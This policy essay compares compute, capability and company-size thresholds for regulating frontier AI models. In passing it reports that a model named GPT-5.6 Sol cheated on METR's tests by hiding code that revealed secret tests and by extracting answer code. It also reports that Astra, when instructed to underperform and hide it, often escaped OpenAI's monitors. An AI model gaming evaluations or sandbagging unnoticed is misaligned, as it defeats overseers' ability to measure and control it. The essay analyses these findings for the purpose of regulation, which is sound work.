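A total for one model also leaves out the experiments and abandoned runs that preceded it. Denain and Wu, in a March 2026 article in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, conclude that final training runs account for a minority of research and development spending on compute. Leaving out the earlier experiments and runs makes sense if the aim is to predict what the finished model can do. But the industry has no standard for any of these choices, as Pistillo and colleagues note, so two honest developers with identical models could report totals on opposite sides of a threshold.

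### Checking a developer's figure

Developers calculate their own training compute, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no technical way to verify that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Bommasani and colleagues warn about the risks of letting companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, citing an earlier New York City law on hiring software. Hardly any companies published what that law required, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking it or weren't covered by it.

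Cloud companies' records are the best check available now. These companies already log how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill by the chip-hour. But an invoice doesn't show how fast the chips ran, which can determine whether a training run crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days. At full speed they would perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations, but training never runs at full speed. At 35% of full speed the total is 9 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and at 45% it is 1.2 × 10^26, above it. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, gets no outside invoice at all.

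Other signals are less precise. Electricity use can show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training a model or running a climate simulation. Software that analyses power and network patterns has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

In principle, chips could count the operations used in training. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that purpose-built, tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. If work began in 2027, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2035.

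Training spread over many sites would make all of this harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. If developers learn to train powerful models across many small clusters, the first condition fails. The paper's suggested responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A government might accept such measures to enforce a ban, but they seem excessive for a law that only requires a report.

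A reporting law could rely on two calculations of training compute, one from parameters and tokens and the other from chips and running time, which developers would submit with the supporting records. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would then have to falsify two sets of documents consistently, and many employees could notice. This requirement would probably expose a figure that was wrong by a factor of five, but it wouldn't settle a dispute over whether a model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

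### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only one company on the list, Inflection, had stated its figure in an announcement. Where it could, Epoch estimated the compute of the other models from the formula or from the number of chips and the training time. Where developers had disclosed too little, it estimated compute from test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve to the scores of models with known compute and read off the compute that matched the new model's score. It then took the median across tests.

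Epoch tested this last method by hiding the compute of models for which it had figures and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch couldn't tell whether another 22 models were above that threshold.

Two models on the same list have estimates above the 10^26 threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Several other models have no numerical estimate. Sexton, drawing on Epoch's 2025 work, wrote in May 2026 that "only a handful" were above 10^26.

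The number of models above each compute threshold will grow quickly if past trends continue. For each of three scenarios, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each year from investment, the price of computing and the length of runs. It then assumes that the year's other models will be distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

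| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment stalls | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Sexton projects 357 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold by 2030. This forecast understates how many models a regulator would face, because it covers only "notable" models (those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise significant) and counts a base model and everything trained on top of it as one. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model, although the company released them separately. A law that requires a new report for each substantially changed version would produce many more reports than there are models in the table.

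The opposite error is also possible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the doubts that followed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 to widespread disappointment. If developers had stopped making their main training runs larger, fewer models would have crossed 10^26. But the article concluded that the race to scale up wasn't over, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use a thousand times the compute of the largest at the time of writing if existing trends continued. Even in the conservative scenario, with only three models a year near the size of the largest, the number above 10^26 reaches 61.

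### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold ends up covering some models it shouldn't and missing others it should cover. Pistillo and colleagues quote a prediction by two legal scholars, Winter and Bullock, that any precise rule based on compute will become "both overinclusive and underinclusive" soon after it takes effect.

A fixed compute threshold covers too many models because training runs keep growing. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would reach about 10^28 FLOP by February 2027. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then have used a hundredth of the compute of the largest, but its developer would still have to file the reports required of frontier developers.

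A fixed compute threshold covers too little because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years. A capability that needed 10^26 operations would then need 10^25 after about 2.1 years if *r* is 3, or about 1.3 years if *r* is 6. If a model with an alarming capability only just reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2027, an equally capable successor could fall below that threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's threshold of 10^25 between spring 2028 and early 2029.

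Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools, can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. They suggest a safety buffer, which means setting the threshold low enough to allow for such improvements. To cover every model that could be raised to the level of a 10^26 model in this way, a legislature would have to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24. That is below the EU's threshold and would cover a great many ordinary models.

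Changing the threshold can't correct both kinds of ageing. Raising it exempts harmless models but also more of the small, capable ones, and lowering it covers more of both. Which error is worse depends on the risk. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models because nobody knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But if the concern is help with making a pathogen, that help is as dangerous from a cheap model in 2029 as from an expensive one in 2026, unless defences have improved.

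One proposed remedy is to count *effective compute*, which adjusts for improvements in efficiency as economists adjust wages for inflation. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^25 operations in 2028 would count as about 2.4 × 10^27 in 2023 terms. This would cover small, capable models, but it would also cover even more models overall, and there is no agreed way to measure the efficiency gain. Developers could no longer tell from their own records whether the law applied to them, and being able to do so was one of the reasons for choosing compute.

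### Who may move the threshold

The alternative is to let an official or agency change the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 gave this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047 would have given it to a state agency. Current laws and pending bills divide the power differently.

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The AI Act sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold and no formula for adjusting it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who wrote a technical framework for the EU threshold, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

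California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature, which must pass an amendment for them to take effect. A bill in the US House of Representatives would let the federal regulator raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

Suppose that in 2028 several models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations prove able to find and exploit software flaws unaided. The EU's threshold would already cover them. In California, the department could recommend a lower threshold in its next annual report, and the legislature might enact it about a year later. Under the House bill, the regulator could not change the threshold.

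There is a reasonable case for the raise-only rule, which lets an agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Smaller companies can be sure that the agency won't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. The rule also deals with growth in the number of large models, which is more predictable than gains in training efficiency. It doesn't address those gains, so a law with such a rule needs another way to cover small, dangerous models.

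The timetable probably matters more than it appears to. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for reviews. Every agency surveyed said such reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. Combining the EU's power with California's annual date would be better than using either alone. Pistillo and colleagues would also let an agency put an urgent change into force before taking public comments.

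### The case against compute, and the case for a filter

These rules help only if compute is the right thing to measure, and Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that it isn't. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much depends on how people use a model after training.

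*Inference*, the computing that a finished model does when someone uses it, is the clearest example. No existing threshold counts it, though more of it often produces better answers. The model can reason longer before it replies, or attempt the same problem a hundred times while other software picks the best attempt. For the model with 49 billion active parameters, a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 10^17 operations. That is a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold, so a user could easily afford it for an important problem.

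Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers once might take only 10^24 when it can use far more inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the saving is probably smaller for some tasks. Repeated attempts help most where software can check the answer, for example by running a piece of code, and finding security flaws is one such task. Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores because those models owe part of their performance to inference, which is indirect evidence that the link between training compute and performance has loosened.

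Ansari lists three other ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, or expanding an existing model. A developer might also link several models that are each below the threshold. Companies already use some of these techniques to save money, so a regulator couldn't infer from the technique alone that a developer intended to evade the law.

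Lowering the threshold far enough to deal with all this would be impractical. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns using small models with the compute that ordinary businesses and researchers use. It concluded that limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would significantly disrupt the businesses and researchers. The study concerns restrictions on access to compute, which are more burdensome than a duty to report, but the number of models covered would be a problem for reporting too. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and most of them were of no interest to a safety regulator.

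Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper is the best-known defence, present training compute as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look, after which other evidence determines what the developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical. They conclude that a legislature should not use compute alone and that, if it uses compute at all, it should probably use it as a first filter. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that a compute figure establishes how dangerous a model is, so the disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

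If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the burden on the developer depends on the duty it triggers. A short notice takes a few hours, but a full risk assessment with outside evaluators takes far more work, so the developer should have some way to contest it, as it does under the AI Act. Missing a dangerous model does more harm. Because such a model may be small, a better threshold won't prevent this, and the law can cover the model only through a separate route. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations. Sexton notes that California and New York have no equivalent power, so a developer whose model can break into a power grid but took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train would not have to file a release report in either state.

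## Thresholds based on what a model can do

Reporting duties could instead depend on a model's dangerous abilities, which would cover small but dangerous models. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which duties begin. For example, they might begin when a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. Bommasani and colleagues cite a parallel from product safety. US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory tests the product itself, whatever it cost to make. Nobody can yet measure a model's dangerous abilities as cleanly as a laboratory can measure lead.

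### Abilities, risks and test scores

A *risk threshold* combines the probability of a harm with its size, for example "less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people". Risk depends not only on what the model can do but also on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and how well its possible victims can defend themselves. A model that can write attack code is far more dangerous on a public website than on an isolated computer, even though its capability is the same.

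OpenAI uses capability levels to trigger safeguards and a judgement about risk to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for severe risks, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the second version, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. If so, OpenAI decides case by case how much assurance is enough.

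A *benchmark score*, the result of one standard test, is only evidence of a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, illustrates the difference. In biology, the High level depends on whether a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI can't ask novices to make a pathogen, so it mainly uses four sets of questions about laboratory work, most of them about experiments that have gone wrong. It compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how well human experts performed.

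| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three if refusals count as correct. OpenAI counts them as correct because a trained refusal can hide an ability the model still has. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and said further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

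A legislature could define the threshold by a test score or by an ability. A score such as "more than 31% on the virology test" is precise, but a model might exceed it and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Legislators are worried about the ability itself, but if the law said "meaningful help to a novice", two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model provides it.

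### Who sets the level and who measures it

OpenAI set the levels it applied to Astra and ran many of the tests itself. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google have adopted similar policies. In other cases, outsiders test the model but the developer still sets the level. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

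EU law sets the threshold at "high-impact capabilities", and a provider must notify the Commission when its model reaches that threshold. A government can also control the test, as the US government does with its classified cyber benchmark.

A developer that sets its own capability threshold can also change it. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise it. But if a law applies only when a model reaches "the developer's own Critical level", the developer can change when the law applies without the legislature's approval.

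These private levels already matter for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. The Code requires signatories to define capability tiers but lets them decide where each tier begins.

Independent evaluators depend on the developer for access. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator whose findings trigger legal duties would need the right to access the model and to report to the regulator without the developer's consent.

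### How OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity refers to *zero-day exploits*, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical, real-world systems and turn them into zero-day exploits, with no human involved;
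- it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack against well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It then paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites this preliminary finding and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

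OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the final determination on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of these flaws. In one task, according to OpenAI, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead.

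OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two zero-day flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

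This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but weaker evidence that Astra met the exact wording. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's expert-led examples in *Path to Astra* come from one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it chose the cautious answer. A company facing a costly legal duty could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

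OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement and initially limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The Critical level did not prevent the release because OpenAI judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

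A legislature could usefully borrow the standard OpenAI applied on 7 August. The company began its stricter controls when it could no longer rule out the capability, and confirmed the capability more than three weeks later. If a legal duty began only at confirmation, a developer would have a reason to keep testing for as long as possible.

### The argument for a capability trigger

The case for using capability as the legal trigger comes down to four premises:

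1. The harm that a model could do depends mainly on what it can do.
2. Someone can find out what it can do before the duty falls due.
3. The measurement is reliable enough to decide a legal question.
4. A low result shows that the model lacks the ability.

If all four were true, a capability threshold would cover the dangerous models and leave the others alone, which no compute threshold can do.

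Some kinds of harm depend less on a model's capability than others. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that systemic harm often comes from the way institutions use models and connect them with each other. For example, many employers and lenders could adopt the same biased model and so discriminate against the same people. The model need not be among the most capable, so a capability threshold would probably miss it, but a threshold based on the number of users might not.

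The premise holds much better for the narrower American category of catastrophic risk. A model that can't help anyone make a pathogen won't add much to the danger of an engineered epidemic, however many people use it. Capability alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely, but a reporting duty requires only a good reason to ask the developer for more information. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to its aim, using test results for dangerous misuse and measures of impact for large-scale disruption.

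### The order problem

Nobody knows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until someone tests it. A law that applies only to models with a dangerous ability must therefore also require tests of models that turn out not to have it. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duty to report by not testing. A court might later decide that the developer should have known, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

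Pistillo and colleagues point out that thorough evaluations take time and money that universities and small companies may not have. If every developer had to test its models, a student who trained a modest model for a thesis would have to commission a cyber evaluation to prove that the law did not apply.

Testing a model's capabilities only after training is a more serious problem for some duties than for others. If a report is due at release, the developer can test the finished model before writing it. But a duty to protect a dangerous model against theft should apply as soon as the model exists. If training ends on 1 May and the tests end on 1 June, the law requires no special protection during the month in between. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about rules on training data, which a developer can't follow if it learns only after deployment that they apply.

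Developers can shorten the gap by testing partly trained versions of a model. A law could require this, for example each time training compute doubles. The law would still need some basis other than test results for deciding which developers must begin testing, because no results exist before training starts.

### The measurement problem

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

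GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests' contents, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated these attempts.

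| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

If a law imposed duties at a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under either of the others. Even the usual method doesn't settle whether the model would be covered, because its confidence interval includes 24 hours. When METR discards the attempts, the upper limit is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

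A legislature could settle the dispute by prescribing the usual method, but a model that cheats more would then get a lower score and might escape the reporting duty. Cheating can also be relevant to the danger. A model that breaks into the test system to find the answer has not written the program it was asked for, but it has shown a skill that a cyber evaluation should detect.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion was an expert judgement, and a developer that objected to it would have had many grounds to challenge it in court.

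Experts disagree about how easily an outsider could check such a judgement. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders may be able to reproduce evaluation results, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring a developer's computers. Pistillo and colleagues consider evaluations much harder to verify, because there is no standard method and the work can require deep access to the model. They can both be right, because an evaluator with access can rerun a published test but not a year of training, while a second evaluator who chooses a different test may reach a different answer.

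### Why a low score proves little

A high score on a sound test shows that a model has the ability being tested, but a low score may mean only that the evaluators failed to draw that ability out, a problem known as *under-elicitation*. OpenAI calls its own test results a lower bound on what its models can do, because better prompts, longer attempts or further training might reveal more.

Developers may also have reason to want a low score. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if the law relies on a known benchmark, a company could train its model to do badly on it without removing the underlying ability. Even an honest company can choose whichever of several reasonable tests makes its model look safest.

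A model may recognise that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests and conceal it, the company's monitors often failed to notice, but this doesn't show that Astra would do so without being told to. Poorly designed tests can also contain clues to the answers. In a test of protein binding, OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model worked out from the name of a software variable that each question had exactly one right answer.

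Good tests also stop being useful as models improve. A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish them. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By September it had retired two tests for that level because models had saturated them. A statute that named those tests would have needed an amendment within seven months. A better statute would describe the ability and leave an agency to publish and replace the tests.

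Replacement tests also need new thresholds, which can be hard to justify. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests and set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds were difficult to set and expects to change them. Provisional thresholds are reasonable for a company's internal process, but a regulator would have to defend them to a developer whose model scored just above one.

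### ESM3

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that nobody has tested them experimentally. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

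ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. Qureshi and colleagues are probably mistaken in attributing this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. The standard formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of that size trained on the 771 billion tokens they report. For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer to their figure.

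The correction matters because President Biden's order had a special threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. That threshold would have covered the largest version, which users can reach only through a service with safety filters, but the version that anyone can run at home without those filters would have been well below it.

In the EU, a model must also count as general-purpose before the Commission can designate it below 10^25 FLOP, although Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet the language criterion. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the guidelines are not binding and that a recital of the Act supports a broader reading, under which models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training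 count as general.

They suggest that the Commission could designate ESM3 on that broader reading and then revise the guidelines. Parliament and the Council could instead amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk. That would take longer but leave less room for a legal challenge. They also propose adding biological models to the EU's export controls, which would not help against misuse inside the EU.

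A capability threshold could cover ESM3 if its wording applied to any AI model and its tests suited a protein model. ESM3 can't take OpenAI's virology test because it can't read the questions. It might be able to attempt a task that OpenAI uses for the Critical level, predicting how well altered versions of a virus's outer shell will assemble. OpenAI reports that a simple method based on ESM-2, an older protein model, scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. A regulator couldn't tell from these scores how ESM3 would do, so it would have to run the test, and it would need a legal reason to single out ESM3 before knowing the result.

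### Testing in two stages

One answer to the order problem, suggested by Pistillo and colleagues, is to require evaluations for models above a compute threshold and then set developers' obligations according to the capabilities found. Developers would know before training whether they had to test, and students and most small companies would be exempt.

The table shows how such a law might treat four models if it set the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP and defined the dangerous ability as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided.

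| Training compute | Test result | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Ability clearly absent | A short notice with the test results |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Ability present | A full risk report, with safeguards and stronger security |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Evaluators can't rule it out | The same as if the ability were present, until better tests settle the matter |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Nobody has to test | Nothing |

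The EU instead applies the full set of duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider can then argue that its model lacks the capabilities to justify them. In California, compute and revenue determine the content of the release report, regardless of test results. South Korea combines compute with additional criteria. The two-stage design places less of a burden on the developer of a large but harmless model than the EU's rules do, so a legislature could set a lower compute threshold and cover more models.

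Developers also have an incentive under this design to find no dangerous capabilities, since they would then face lighter duties. The law would need to set a minimum standard of testing, including tests of a version of the model without trained refusals, and let the regulator or an independent evaluator repeat the tests. Placing the burden of proof on the developer would also help, because the full duties would then apply if its tests were too weak to show that the model lacks those capabilities.

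A test result that shows no dangerous abilities can also become outdated. A developer might test a model in March, find that it can't exploit software flaws, and in June connect it to tools that let it do so. Developers should have to test again after a substantial change to a model, and when a better method of drawing out its abilities becomes available. Once a model is free to download, other people can make such changes without telling the developer.

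The model in the last row of the table remains the hardest case. A lower compute threshold for biological models would cover some specialised systems, though it would have to be far below 10^23 to cover the downloadable version of ESM3. For other models, the regulator needs the power to order tests below the threshold and a way to learn which models to test. Outside researchers can examine a public model and report concerns. If a small model exists only inside the company that trained it, the warning would probably have to come from an employee.

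## Thresholds based on company size

A legislature can also set thresholds for the developer instead of the model. This approach, called *entity-based regulation*, covers developers that meet some condition, usually a level of revenue or AI spending. Companies already record both figures for their accounts, and legislatures have long used such tests. Bommasani and colleagues mention a US rule that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties.

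Regulators could instead identify frontier companies by their models' performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. But it acknowledges problems with such a cut-off, and suggests that they help explain why regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Its sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new, well-funded company could be covered before it finishes its first large training run.

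Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that models change faster than the companies that build them. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think a threshold of 10^26 operations would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. A spending test would have covered OpenAI whatever size of model it released. They count only five to ten US companies at the frontier and expect that group to change slowly enough for legislators to track.

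A rule that applies to companies also avoids the need to define a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law requiring a report on each new model must specify which of these changes create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers disclose at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or running. Developers would also disclose any decision made between these disclosures that was likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whatever they called it.

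Other risks arise before release, or don't come from any single model. The Australian intrusion of June 2026, for example, happened before release. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's models. A developer might have one model that is a highly capable agent but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that does know some. Testing each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

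Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can examine each drug because its manufacturer can't usually make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer that runs its models on its own servers is more like a bank, since it can weaken a safeguard or connect a model to new tools at any time.

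The comparison with bank supervision is a good one, but it supports continuing duties more than a size threshold. Bank supervision works because supervisors keep checking the bank. A law that requires a large developer only to publish a web page on release day provides little of the benefit that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

### What a size test misses

A size test handles small models from large companies well, as o1-mini shows, but not capable models from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning of the two objections they discuss. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help people make weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer for regulating those models. They suggest a separate regime if only a few such firms exist, and heavy investment in defences in any case. The California Legislature likewise acknowledges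 in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

The sample definition would also leave out the developer of a specialised system such as the protein-design model ESM3, however much it spent, because only spending on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" counts towards the $1 billion.

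Revenue tests can miss AI laboratories that investors fund for years before they sell anything. *More on SB 53*, a commentary by a critic of the California bill, objects that a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it. The commentary also gives the practical argument for an exemption, which is that compliance costs could protect established companies from new rivals. KQED reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised SB 53 partly for distinguishing large companies from small ones, because his company did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". Protecting competition is a sensible reason to exempt a company with forty employees and a modest budget, but not one that spends over a billion dollars a year, and a spending test can distinguish between them.

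The argument from continuous supervision is weaker for open-weight models, because supervising a developer achieves less when it can't restore safeguards that others have removed from downloaded copies. Free models may also bring in little revenue. A test of total company revenue would still cover Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, but a test of AI revenue would require someone to decide how much of its advertising revenue depends on AI. *More on SB 53* raises the concern that an original developer might have to report again whenever someone else substantially modifies its open model. That seems mistaken, because the statute places the duty on a frontier developer that itself deploys the modified version.

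Company-size thresholds can include foreign developers, but it is harder to check whether those developers meet them. California's definition does not limit revenue to sales in the state or in the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but it counts AI spending only if the company paid or incurred it in such commerce. It is unclear whether that includes the wages a Chinese laboratory pays its engineers in China. A US regulator also could not easily inspect the laboratory's accounts. Outsiders can often estimate the training compute of open models, but they can't determine a developer's payroll from the model it releases.

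### Three tests compared

California's SB 53 measures company size by revenue alone, the FRONTIER Act by revenue and spending together, and the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June by either one. All three also require a model above a compute threshold, so none is the purely entity-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. They regard combining the two kinds of threshold as a sensible intermediate step that keeps some of the drawbacks of compute thresholds.

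| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue | Over $500 million, from any source | Over $50 million, from any source | Over $500 million, from AI |
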